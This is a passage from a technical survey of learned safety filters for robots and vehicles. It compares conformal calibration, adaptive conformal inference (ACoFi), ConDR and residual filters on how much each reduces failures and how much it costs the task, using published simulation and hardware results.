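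The 10% error rate is an average over possible calibration sets. A single set of 99 states could easily give 7% or 13%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration examples, which usually keep the rate between 8% and 12%.

The guarantee also holds only on average over states. Suppose 90 of the 99 calibration states are slow approaches to the wall, where the critic makes no error, and nine are fast approaches, where it overestimates safety by 3 m. The 90th smallest score is zero, so the filter gets no margin and every fast approach is an error.

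A designer can calibrate fast and slow approaches separately if there are enough examples of each. No method can do this for every individual state without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) cites proofs that such a method would need intervals of infinite expected length, and a filter with an infinite margin would never let the task policy act.

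### Calibrating before deployment

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai use conformal prediction to choose a fixed margin. They first run the system many times using a provisional filter with zero margin, and pick one state at random from each run. They score each state by how much the critic overestimates its value, which they measure by running the fallback from that state. The quantile q of these scores becomes the trigger margin. The deployed filter applies this margin to the learned value of the state that the task policy's action would lead to.

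For a state like those in the calibration set, the critic overestimates the fallback's value by more than q with probability at most α. Tabbara and colleagues used 10,000 calibration states and α = 0.06. With that many states, the error rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of only about 0.24 percentage points, so sampling noise has little effect on it.

The bound applies to a single state, not to a whole run, so errors can accumulate from step to step. Most of these errors would be harmless because they would occur far from the boundary.

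The bound also applies to safe and dangerous states together. If the fallback would fail from only 5% of the sampled states, the critic could overrate all of them by more than q without exceeding the 6% limit.

The calibration states may also differ from those the deployed filter evaluates. Calibration uses states the system visited, while the deployed filter evaluates states the task policy proposes to enter, including some that the provisional filter would have prevented the system from entering. Changing the margin adds to this mismatch.

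### One value function or five

Tabbara and colleagues tested the method on a simulated highway, where a car had to overtake a slower vehicle while avoiding an oncoming one. The task policy drove straight ahead and ignored both other vehicles. The researchers trained five pairs of critic and fallback that differed only in their random starting weights. No state on this road can have a value above 10, so the largest margin in the table is almost a quarter of the maximum.

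| Filter | Margin q at α = 0.06 | Runs with a collision or road departure, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 3 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Model 4 | 1.04 | 2 |
| Model 5 | 1.16 | 3 |
| Model 1 | 1.61 | 4 |
| Model 2 | 2.37 | 11 |
| All five, choosing a fallback at every step | – | 2 |
| All five, keeping the chosen fallback | – | 3 |
| Task policy alone | – | 23 |

The models with larger margins failed more often. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that a large margin makes the fallback take over far from danger, in states that were rare in its training. A large q also suggests a poor critic, so we can't tell from comparing models how much harm the margin itself did. Lowering α for a given model, which raises its margin, did not steadily reduce failures either, although 50 runs are too few to establish a trend.

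The ensemble did about as well as the best single model, even though it included Model 2. It therefore protects a designer who doesn't know which training run went wrong. But in this experiment, the ranking by q matched the ranking by failures. A designer who chose the model with the smallest q would have picked the best one and needed only one critic during deployment.

Because one model's approval is enough, calibrating each of the five models at 6% does not calibrate the ensemble at 6%. In the worst case, the models make their errors in different states, and the chance that at least one bound is wrong is 30%.

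The method's second test avoids these problems by using complete runs from new starting states. If k of N runs fail, the probability of a safe run follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution, whose mean is (N − k)/(N + 1). With two failures in 50 runs, the mean is 94% and the failure rate is below about 12% with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure.

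This test measures actual failures and doesn't depend on the critic's accuracy. However, its results apply only to starting states, traffic and a task policy like those in the test. If any of these changes, the designer has to repeat the test.

### The cost of a bound on unsafe actions

Another way to calibrate is to use only unsafe actions, which bounds the share of them that the filter accepts. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) did this for a ball moving through a simulated maze. The fallback brakes, and an action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or a block during the action or the braking that follows. For a permitted acceptance rate of 2%, they set the threshold so that only ten of 598 unsafe calibration actions would pass.

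The filters' input was a compressed description of camera images and the ball's motion, and only the images showed the block. One filter's description came from an ordinary world model, another's from a world model also trained on safety labels, and a third's from a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

| Description used by the filter | Unsafe actions accepted | Unsafe actions accepted when the block is the cause | Safe actions refused |
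|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters came within sampling error of the 2% target, but the first could not detect the block. Mootz and colleagues tested it on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, with the same action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. It still met the overall bound because walls cause most of the unsafe actions.

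The bound also doesn't limit how many safe actions the filter refuses. A filter that scored actions at random could meet the 2% limit by refusing 98% of all actions, safe or not. Even with good information, a stricter limit makes the filter refuse more safe actions. With the separate encoder, lowering the permitted rate from 2% to 0.2% raised the share of safe actions refused from 16% to 28%.

These refusals reduced the number of goals the planner reached. It reached 72% of the reachable goals without a filter, 39% with the first filter and 32% with the second. With the separate encoder and a slightly stricter classifier, it still reached 72%. The calibration used random actions, and Mootz and colleagues have not yet extended the bound to the actions a planner proposes.

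### Adjusting the trigger during a run

Adaptive conformal inference changes the margin during use, so it does not need exchangeable data. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). After each prediction, the method widens the next bound if the error exceeded the current one and narrows it otherwise.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* applies this to a learned filter and calls the result Adaptive Conformal Filtering, or ACoFi. After each action a, the machine reaches a new state x′ and ACoFi does the following:

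1. It recomputes the critic's training target with the state actually reached: R = (1 − γ)·g(x) + γ·min{ g(x), V̂(x′) }.
2. It computes the score S = max{ Q̂(x, a) − R, 0 }, which is the amount by which the critic's prediction exceeded its own assessment one step later.
3. It records an error, err = 1, if S is greater than the current quantile q, and err = 0 otherwise.
4. It updates the working error rate: α_new = α_old + η·(α − err), where α is the target rate and η is a step size.
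5. It sets q to the (1 − α_new) quantile of all past scores. If α_new is above 1, q is zero. If α_new is below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of past scores, q is infinite.
6. It lets the task policy's next action a′ through only if Q̂(x′, a′) is above the moving threshold q + γ·ε + (1 − γ)·g(x′).

The last two terms of the threshold account for the discount, so that the learned value should still be at least ε one step later. For a car 11.5 m from the wall, with γ = 0.98, ε = 0.1 m and q = 0.5 m, the threshold is about 0.83 m.

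With a target of α = 0.2 and η = 0.05, each error lowers the working rate by 0.04 and each correct step raises it by 0.01. One error in every five steps therefore leaves it unchanged. If the working rate starts at 0.2, five errors in a row bring it to zero, which makes q infinite and forces a handover.

The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. Over T steps, the average error rate equals

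α + (α_first − α_last)/(η·T).

When q is infinite, no further errors can occur, so the working rate never falls below −η. With the settings above, the average error rate is therefore at most 20% plus 5/T, no matter how the data change.

### What ACoFi achieved in simulation

The first experiment used a simulated car with a fixed speed and controllable steering. Its task policy steered towards a goal and ignored two obstacles. The critic used overhead images and had learned from runs with regular motion. In some tests, random disturbances changed the speed, the steering or both. The experiment compared ACoFi with a fixed threshold of 0.1 over 16 runs of about 600 steps each, and the table gives averages per run.

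| Disturbance | Steps below the required value: fixed | Same: ACoFi | Steps controlled by the fallback: fixed | Same: ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Steering | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Speed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

The car reached all its goals with either filter. ACoFi spent fewer steps below the required value, but it also used the fallback more in every condition. A higher fixed threshold might have achieved the same improvement, so this experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of adaptation.

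The second experiment, CarGoal, was harder. A simulated car had to use camera images to reach a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles. Each method had 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Method | Steps controlled by the fallback | Steps below the required value | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | – | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 435.0 | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 438.3 | 54.1 | 0.96 |
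| ACoFi, α = 0.4 | 415.8 | 44.0 | 1.32 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.3 | 420.1 | 40.2 | 0.92 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 424.4 | 36.0 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 463.4 | 19.9 | 0.80 |

The evidence for adaptation is stronger here. At α = 0.4, ACoFi used the fallback less than the fixed threshold did, spent less than a third as many steps below the required value, and reached slightly more goals. At α = 0.1, it reduced the steps below the required value from 140.1 to 19.9 but reached only 0.80 goals.

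Both kinds of filter interfered heavily with the task. The fixed threshold overrode the task policy on 43.5% of steps and reduced the number of goals by 80%. Neither filter is close to least-restrictive in practice, although the results don't show how many of the interventions were necessary.

### What the long-run guarantee leaves out

ACoFi's guarantee applies to the average error rate over many steps. A run of 100 steps can contain 25 errors without violating it, and a single error at the wrong moment can cause a crash. The paper's abstract therefore calls the guarantee soft rather than hard.

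The average also includes steps on which the fallback acted, so it does not support the paper's conclusion that at least a share 1 − α of the task policy's own steps will keep the required value. At α = 0.1 in CarGoal, the long-run bound permits about 100 errors in 1,000 steps. The task policy acted on only about 537 of those steps, and all 100 errors could fall on them, giving it an error rate of about 19%.

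The errors and the reported violations both concern the learned value. The results of both experiments omit how often the car hit an obstacle. ACoFi compares the critic's prediction with the critic's own assessment one step later, so a critic can score well if its values are wrong but consistent from one step to the next.

The car with weak brakes shows how this can fail. Its critic assumes the car brakes at 5 m/s², but it actually brakes at 4 m/s². While the car coasts towards the wall at 10 m/s, the critic correctly predicts how its own value will change, so every score is zero if we ignore the discount. The mismatch first appears when the fallback brakes, and the first nonzero score is only about 0.2 m. Over the whole stop, these errors add up to the 2.5 m by which the filter switched too late. Tabbara and colleagues' calibration would detect the full 2.5 m because it runs the fallback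 to the end.

A long quiet period can also weaken the filter, because the update rule has no upper limit on the working error rate. If the score stays at zero for 180 steps, the rate rises from 0.2 to 2.0, and about 25 errors in a row are then needed to bring it back to 1. Until then, q stays at zero.

Steps with an infinite quantile always count as correct, because no score can exceed it. A filter can therefore improve its record by handing control to the fallback policy. *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022) examined how often adaptive conformal inference makes such unlimited predictions without good reason. In one simulated case with a step size of 0.05, it made unlimited predictions at 562 points. A version with a step size of 0.01 made a limited prediction that turned out to be wrong at only 53 of those points (9.4%). If a filter behaves similarly, most handovers forced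 by an infinite quantile are needless.

ACoFi also does not certify its fallback. With an infinite quantile and the weak brakes, the car could hit the wall while the method recorded no errors.

Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, also object that the standard update treats a near miss and a catastrophe alike, which they call "severity-blindness". They multiply each error by 1 + β·c, where c is the cost of the failure, from 0 to 1. With β = 4 and the settings above, the worst failure lowers the working error rate by 0.24 instead of 0.04. They report fewer and less costly violations than with the standard update. However, the cost is zero until the system breaks a constraint, so the stronger correction helps only if the system survives the first failure.

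### Measuring the world model's errors

*When World Models Lie* addresses the problem of self-consistent critics by checking the world model against observations. At each step, the world model predicts the next compressed description of the scene. When the next camera image arrives, an encoder computes a description from it. The prediction error is the distance between the two descriptions.

Adaptive conformal inference turns recent errors into a radius around the next prediction. The filter searches within that radius for the description with the lowest learned value, and switches to the fallback policy if this value is too low. The radius is small when predictions are accurate, so the filter behaves much like an ordinary one. As predictions become less accurate, the radius grows to include worse outcomes and the filter intervenes earlier.

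Calibration runs set an upper limit on the radius, so a burst of errors doesn't automatically force a handover as it does in ACoFi. The filter starts at that limit and adjusts the radius as data arrive.

The guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the hardware trial's settings, the limit is 45% of steps plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer, and it holds with a probability of at least 75%. The guarantee requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs, and they may not once the filter intervenes. *When World Models Lie* states that the method provides no formal guarantee of safety.

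In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps, and the car hit an obstacle. UNISafe, which treats unfamiliar situations as failures, did not react in time either, because the models in its ensemble all made the same wrong predictions. The new method's prediction error rose sharply as the car entered the zone, and the fallback steered the car away. The method can react only after a prediction error occurs, so it would not detect the weak brakes until the car braked.

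In another simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With the world model's ordinary errors, the new method had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to those of the other filters. When the experimenters delayed the observations or changed the model's time step, the new method had the highest success rate, while UNISafe had fewer failures but often left the robot stuck. More of the new method's runs also ended unfinished, because the task policy had not learned to resume after an intervention.

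The hardware trial consisted of 480 runs in which a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. A run failed if the tomato landed outside. Under normal conditions, all the filters prevented many failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the dustpan, ACoFi and a filter with a fixed threshold prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new method still prevented many. When the world model received images ten steps old, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new method.

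Because of the extra search, the new method took about 40 ms per step, compared with 17 to 18 ms for the others, but this still fitted within the robot's control period of 67 ms. The robot replayed recorded actions in this trial, so the runs don't show whether a live task policy could have finished the throw after the fallback returned control.

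## Simulation tests with a task policy that is left unchanged

ACoFi's tests counted the steps where a learned value was too low. In simulation, researchers can also count actual collisions and drops. They can start every filter from the same states, repeat the runs at many thresholds and, for systems with few state variables, compare the learned value with an exact one. If the task policy stays the same, any difference in the results comes from the filter. Wang and colleagues therefore put every filter in their benchmark around the same task controller and measure both safety and task progress.

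### Reading the intervention rate beside the failure rate

Suppose the car starts 40 m from the wall at 10 m/s. The task policy always coasts, the fallback brakes at 5 m/s², and the filter uses the action test with a margin of zero. A run ends when the car stops or hits the wall.

| Critic's error | Steps under the task policy | Steps under the fallback | Intervention rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
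| 2 m too low | 28 | 20 | 42% | stops 2 m from the wall |
| None | 30 | 20 | 40% | stops at the wall |
| 2 m too high | 32 | 11 | 26% | hits the wall at 4.5 m/s |
| More than 10 m too high | 40 | 0 | 0% | hits the wall at 10 m/s |

The critics that cause crashes have the lowest intervention rates, because they switch to the fallback later and the crash ends the run before the fallback has finished braking. The intervention rate is also a poor measure of caution, because it differs by only two percentage points between the exact critic and the cautious one.

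A low intervention rate is a good result only if the failure rate is also low and well below the rate without a filter. If the failure rate is similarly low without a filter, the task policy may already have been safe. If failures remain, a threshold sweep can help explain them. If a slightly higher threshold removes the failures, the filter was switching to the fallback too late. If more intervention leaves the failure rate unchanged, either the critic does not detect the danger or the fallback cannot prevent the failure.

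The critic can cause a late handover, but so can the time between state readings. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, simulated a robot driving at 0.3 m/s among four round obstacles. The filter had a value computed on a fine grid, an exact model and perfect knowledge of the state. It used the state test with a margin of zero and read the state every 0.1 to 0.4 s. In an example with readings every 0.2 s, the robot drove into an obstacle because the value turned negative between two readings.

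Borquez's remedy is to switch whenever the worst possible action could bring the value to zero before the next reading. For the braking car, this margin would grow with speed, as it should. Borquez still describes the filter as least-restrictive, but it overrides some safe actions because it tests the worst possible action instead of the one the task policy proposes.

### The Q-learning filter of 2024

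Sue and colleagues published an early evaluation of the action test with a learned critic. They began with a point mass that had to stay within 2 m of the centre and below 3 m/s, a system whose exact safe set they could draw. At a threshold of zero, the learned safe set lay entirely inside the exact one, so a higher threshold seemed unnecessary.

A harder test used a simulated car that had to steer to a goal at 1.2 m/s. The shortest path crossed a forbidden circle with a radius of 1 m. A parameter sweep gave a threshold of 67.38, on the scale of the critic's summed rewards. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

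| Method | Episodes without a violation | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy without a filter | 1.7% | 46.4 |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation | 85.5% | 13.4 |
| Filtered task policy | 100% | 7.1 |
| Lagrangian relaxation | 100% | 2.8 |
| Task policy trained with a large penalty | 100% | −2.1 |

The filter had the highest return of the three methods that never failed, but its return was 85% lower than the unfiltered policy's. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because a safe car has to drive around the circle. Raising the threshold made the car safer and reduced its return further. Sue and colleagues report no intervention rate, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from needless overrides.

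The task policy in this table was trained alongside the filter. Sue and colleagues also tested the filter with four policies that were not. Two trained policies and one that chose actions at random had no violations, while a third trained policy avoided them in 98.8% of episodes. Sue and colleagues attribute its failures to the fallback, which samples its actions from a learned distribution. The result with random actions shows that the filter can protect a car whose task policy is useless. But they report only safety for these four policies, and a filter that overrode every action could score just as well.

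Sue and colleagues also tried the method on a real silicone limb that had to bend by less than 30°. They trained the filter in a simulator whose predictions were off by about 15°. The limb stayed within its limit at a threshold of 90, but they describe the filter as very conservative at that setting. A designer therefore can't rely on the theoretical threshold of zero, even though it looked sufficient for the point mass.

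### ConDR: similar intervention rates, different collision rates

*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for several learned values. The method learns only the value and needs the equations of motion, which the fallback uses to choose the control that raises the value fastest. The filter uses the state test and switches to the fallback when the learned value is zero or less.

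ConDR builds on DeepReach, an earlier method that trains a network to satisfy a continuous-time version of the safety Bellman equation. DeepReach penalises errors in both directions equally, so the learned value is often too high. ConDR changes the training in three ways:

- The network's structure prevents the learned value from exceeding the present failure distance.
- A one-sided penalty pushes the value down by a small training margin.
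- A further penalty stops the network from labelling every state unsafe.

Givens and colleagues prove that an exact solution of the shifted equation would never be above the true value, and would be below it by at most the training margin multiplied by the time horizon, which is 0.02 in most of their tests. A trained network only approximates this solution. In a two-aircraft problem called Air3D, ConDR's value was at or below the true one in 96% of states, compared with 66% for DeepReach.

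In Air3D, one aircraft tries to avoid another that pursues it. Air6D describes the same encounter with six state variables instead of three. In the third test, three vehicles must not collide, and in the fourth, a quadrotor must avoid a cylinder. The task policy in every test is to keep moving in the initial direction. There is no destination, so the study has no measure of task success.

For the two aircraft problems, Givens and colleagues used the exact value to select starting states from which the aircraft could avoid a collision. They also ran all four problems from starting states they had not verified. Each cell in the table gives the collision rate, then the intervention rate. MADR is a version of DeepReach that also learns from simulated runs.

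| Test | No filter | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D, verified starts, simple pursuer | 17.8% | 4.6%; 5.4% | 9.0%; 5.3% | 0%; 5.5% |
| Air3D, verified starts, learned pursuer | 21.5% | 4.0%; 7.4% | 17.2%; 7.3% | 0.4%; 6.9% |
| Air6D, verified starts, simple pursuer | 14.0% | 3.4%; 3.8% | 4.8%; 3.7% | 2.1%; 3.7% |
| Air6D, verified starts, learned pursuer | 16.0% | 9.8%; 6.0% | 11.3%; 6.0% | 7.8%; 6.2% |
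| Air3D, unverified starts | 26.5% | 8.3%; 9.4% | 21.9%; 9.3% | 4.7%; 8.8% |
| Air6D, unverified starts | 18.2% | 11.8%; 6.9% | 13.2%; 7.0% | 9.6%; 7.1% |
| Three vehicles, unverified starts | 15.5% | 12.6%; 5.2% | 12.2%; 5.2% | 4.2%; 5.2% |
| Quadrotor, unverified starts | 8.5% | 8.1%; 0.6% | 7.9%; 1.2% | 5.2%; 1.4% |

With the three vehicles, each filter intervened on 5.2% of steps, but ConDR had about a third as many collisions as the other two, so the intervention rate does not indicate the quality of the critic in this case. On the quadrotor, DeepReach had the lowest intervention rate in the table but prevented almost no collisions.

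A perfect filter would have prevented every collision from a verified start, so these collisions are failures of the filter. Even ConDR failed in 7.8% of such runs in Air6D with the learned pursuer. Some collisions from unverified starts may have been unavoidable. The best achievable collision rate is unknown for the three vehicles and the quadrotor, because finding the exact value would take too much computation.

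In Air3D, DeepReach labelled only 0.22% of unsafe states as safe, but 4.6% of its runs from verified starting states ended in a collision with the simple pursuer. This was probably because the pursuer kept forcing the aircraft towards the edge of the safe set.

A filter that intervenes more often is not necessarily safer, because safety depends on the quality of the fallback too. Givens and colleagues also trained a version without the penalty that stops the network from labelling every state unsafe. This version labelled every safe state unsafe, so the fallback was always in control. The aircraft collided in 34.8% of runs, about twice as often as without a filter. The fallback in this study follows the slope of the learned value, which is a poor guide to safety when the network labels every state unsafe.

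DeepReach and MADR could match ConDR's safety with a larger trigger margin. In Air3D, a margin of at least 0.03 eliminated their collisions, but they then intervened 60% to 80% more than ConDR did with no margin. Their original filters had mostly intervened too late, and a uniform margin corrected this but added many overrides.

ConDR's training margin also protects against errors in the model. Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evading aircraft slower than in the filter's model. Collision rates stayed about the same until the relative speed error reached roughly the training margin, for example 5% for a margin of 0.05. A larger margin made the learned unsafe set fit the true one less closely.

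### The robot hand: switching, smoothing and small corrections

*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* provides the most detailed comparison that also measures task success. A simulated robot hand with 16 joints must move a rubber duck to a series of target positions and orientations without dropping it. The test uses 1,024 simulated hands, each with 50 goals and ten seconds per goal. A goal counts as reached if the duck comes within 2 cm and 0.4 radians of the target, and the duck counts as dropped if it is more than 30 cm from the hand. The task policy had finished training before any filter was added.

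The switching filter uses the action test with a fixed margin of 0.001. The project tuned the filter by varying α, the fraction of the critic's predicted values, counted from the worst, that the filter averages. A smaller α makes the filter more cautious. The smooth filter uses the same critic and fallback, with the β constraint described earlier.

The third filter has no critic or threshold when it runs. It adapts ResSafe, a method developed for humanoid robots, and is the project's own preferred design. A network reads the task policy's action and adds a correction to it. In training, the network earned a reward for every step on which the hand kept hold of the object:

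reward = 1 / (1 + w·c),

where c is the mean squared correction over the 16 joints, as a fraction of the action limit, and w sets how much corrections cost. With w = 0.5, a typical correction of 15% of the limit costs only about 1% of the reward. This residual filter can correct every action slightly, so it is not least-restrictive.

The table includes every setting of the switching filter and a selection of the smooth filter's 15 settings.

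| Filter | Goals reached | Goals reached within 1 cm and 0.2 radians | Goals with a drop | Average action change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 88.4% | 9.1% | – |
| Switching, α = 0.5 | 90.8% | 87.0% | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| Switching, α = 0.3 | 87.8% | 83.4% | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Switching, α = 0.2 | 86.1% | 81.0% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Switching, α = 0.1 | 79.3% | 71.3% | 8.2% | 16.5% |
| Switching, α = 0.05 | 60.6% | 50.4% | 5.7% | 30.2% |
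| Smooth, α = 0.3, β = 0.75 | 89.6% | 84.8% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Smooth, α = 0.3, β = 0.9 | 87.4% | 80.4% | 6.6% | 10.8% |
| Smooth, α = 0.3, β = 0.95 | 82.0% | 70.8% | 4.8% | 17.2% |
| Smooth, α = 0.1, β = 0.99 | 9.6% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 55.6% |
| Residual, w = 0.5 | 91.3% | 80.1% | 4.5% | 15.3% |

The last column gives the root mean square of the filter's correction as a percentage of the action limit, not an intervention rate. The value is 10% whether the filter corrects by 10% on every step or by 100% on one step in a hundred.

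At α = 0.5, the switching filter changed the actions very little and did not measurably reduce drops. Lowering α to 0.2 roughly tripled the average change and reduced the goal rate by another 4.7 percentage points, but the drop rate stayed the same. Drops fell substantially only at α = 0.05. Compared with no filter, that setting lost about nine goals for every drop it prevented.

The smooth filter did better than the switching filter with the same critic and fallback. At α = 0.3 and β = 0.75, it changed the actions about as much as the switching filter did at the same α, but the hand dropped the duck less often and reached more goals. At the most cautious setting, the executed actions were close to the fallback's, and the hand dropped the duck on 0.5% of goals. The fallback can evidently hold the duck when it largely determines the actions from the start.

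This suggests that the switching filter failed mainly because it switched to the fallback too late. The evidence is indirect, because a hand that follows the fallback throughout also avoids the difficult grasps that the task policy attempts. The project's researchers give a similar explanation. They observed that an object that seems stably grasped can suddenly slip after a barely visible finger movement. A switching filter has to predict the slip, whereas the residual filter continually makes small corrections.

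The residual filter halved the drops and lost less than one percentage point of goals. With the stricter tolerance, however, it lost 8.3 points. The comparison also favours it in some respects:

- It trained in 8,192 parallel simulations, compared with 1,024 for the critic-based filters.
- Its training used noise-free information about the hand and the duck. The critic-based filters could not rely on this information, because their critic also has to work on a real hand.
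- The project trained three versions of each filter and kept the one that reached the most goals on average over its settings.

Selecting the best of three training runs may matter most, because the residual filter's lead of nine points may owe a lot to one good run. Averaged over its three runs, the residual filter at w = 0.5 reached 80.4% of goals and dropped the duck on 3.8%, close to the smooth filter's 82.0% and 4.8% at α = 0.3 and β = 0.95. The smooth filter's figures also come from the best of three runs, and its average is unpublished. The study's standard errors, at most 0.6 points for goals, cover variation between simulated hands but not between training runs.

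The project compared the filters only on the duck. It tested the other three objects with the residual filter alone, again at w = 0.5.

| Object | Goals reached without a filter | Goals reached with the residual filter | Drops without a filter | Drops with the residual filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | 94.8% | 94.4% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Lightbulb | 93.8% | 97.2% | 6.5% | 2.4% |
| Wineglass | 88.6% | 91.3% | 6.1% | 2.5% |

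The hand reached more goals with the filter than without it when handling the lightbulb and the wineglass. After a drop, the hand has to wait for the next goal before it gets the object back, so preventing drops can also help it reach more goals. The project's trials on a real hand used only the residual filter, so the hard-switching results come entirely from simulation.

### Which overrides were necessary?

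None of these studies counts needless overrides directly, but a simulator makes this possible. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) provides a suitable definition, under which the filter may override the task policy only if a randomly drawn sequence of later actions has at most a small probability of keeping the system safe. If that maximum is zero, the filter is least-restrictive.

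An experimenter could apply this definition to any filter. After each override, the simulator would return to the same state, execute the rejected action and try many random continuations. A single safe continuation would prove that the override was needless. If 300 random continuations all failed, the experimenter could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all random continuations from that state are safe. This would not prove that the override was necessary, because a car that can be saved only by full braking on every step would fail almost every random test.

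Another useful measure is the share of runs that are both safe and successful. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) reports it for a simulated robot that follows a general-purpose manipulation policy. The paper's safety filter looks ahead from an exact copy of the simulator's state and chooses among the policy's candidate actions. It uses a fallback only if every candidate looks unsafe and the fallback is predicted to cause fewer violations.

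On the LIBERO-10 tasks, the filter reduced the success rate from 88% to 83%, but the share of runs that were both safe and successful rose by 19.5 percentage points. The share of runs that succeeded but broke a safety rule must therefore have fallen by 24.5 points. The success rate alone would have made the filter look harmful, because it includes successful runs that broke a safety rule.

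## Experiments that train the task policy under the filter

Most of the task policies in the simulations above had never acted under a filter before the test. A task policy can also train with the filter running, so that it can adapt to the overrides. The car that ended up against the wall could then learn to steer toward the opening, because pushing at the wall earns no reward. However, a filter that blocks actions during training might prevent the policy from learning the best way to do the task.

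### The filter as part of the environment

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not lower the best return a safe policy can reach. They treat the filter as part of the environment. The task policy proposes an action a, the filter executes F(x, a), and the learning algorithm sees only the reward and the next state. Their theorem has three parts:

- If training starts in the maximal safe set, the system never fails, whatever the task policy proposes.
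- A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments with fixed rules and bounded rewards also converges under the filter.
- A policy that is optimal under the filter, and runs with the same filter afterwards, earns as much as the best policy that never fails.

The first part repeats the earlier safety proof. The second holds because an environment with a fixed filter inside it still has fixed rules. For the third, let J(x) be the highest total reward obtainable from state x, with later rewards discounted by γ. If the policy may choose only safe actions, then

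J(x) = max over safe a of { r(x, a) + γ·J(f(x, a)) },

where r is the task reward. If the policy may propose anything and the filter decides what happens, then

J(x) = max over all a of { r(x, F(x, a)) + γ·J(f(x, F(x, a))) }.

A perfect filter leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones, so the possible values of F(x, a) across all proposals a are exactly the safe actions. The two equations therefore have the same maximum. Because of discounting, each equation has only one solution, so both give the same J. The result also covers nearly optimal policies. If a policy comes within 0.1 of the best return under the filter, the actions that the filter executes earn a return within 0.1 of the best safe return.

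The theorem doesn't imply that overrides become rare. If the fallback's action is the best safe one in some state, a policy that proposes an unsafe action there gets the same reward as one that proposes the safe action itself. An optimal policy may still depend on the filter, so the filter has to stay in place after training.

### What fails with an imperfect filter

If the filter refuses some safe actions, the outputs of F(x, a) no longer include all of them. Training is still safe and can still converge, but only to the best policy that this filter permits. Suppose the car's task is to park as close to the wall as possible. With an exact critic and a trigger margin of 1 m, the car always stops more than 1 m away, however long it trains. If the task were to park 3 m from the wall, the same margin might not hurt performance.

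If the filter accepts some unsafe actions, F(x, a) can be unsafe, and the policy with the highest return may be one that fails. For example, if the critic overestimates safety by 1 m and the reward favours a quick arrival, braking late earns more reward. Training can then push the policy towards unsafe actions that the filter accepts, which a frozen policy would choose only by accident, and the car can hit the wall at up to about 3.2 m/s.

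The theorem also requires a filter whose response depends only on the state and the proposed action. Hysteresis breaks this condition because the response also depends on which policy is in control. Including that information in the task policy's state would satisfy the condition again. A filter that keeps learning or adjusts its margin during use changes the environment while the task policy trains in it.

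### Two learned filters in Safety Gymnasium

To test the theorem, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues used a simulated two-wheeled car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safe-learning tasks. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside the wall. The car's sensors gave 72 readings in the first task and 40 in the second, too many to compute a value on a grid.

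The researchers first trained a safety critic and a fallback, then kept both fixed while the task policy learned. They compared two filters:

- The value-based filter applies the usual threshold to the learned value.
- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback. It accepts the action only if the car almost comes to rest without a failure. A stationary car is safe because the obstacles don't move.

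The rollout-based filter had no violations on either task in five training runs. This was expected because it checks what the fallback will do rather than relying on the critic. The value-based filter had some violations, but fewer than two methods without a filter. One was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, with training episodes that ended at any violation. The other was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations.

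On the Goal task, both filtered policies reached about the same return as SAC. On the Circle task, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned faster and reached a clearly higher final return than the one with the value-based filter or SAC. Oh, Nguyen, and colleagues suggest that this filter kept the car from wasting training time on attempts that would have ended at the wall.

The value-based filter's threshold was set to 0.4 m for Goal and 0.1 m for Circle, after repeating the experiment at several values and keeping the one with the highest return and fewest violations. The theoretical value of zero was therefore not the best choice for either. Results for the rejected thresholds are not reported, so readers can't tell how much return is lost with each extra decimetre. On a real machine, such a sweep would cause violations at every threshold that was too low.

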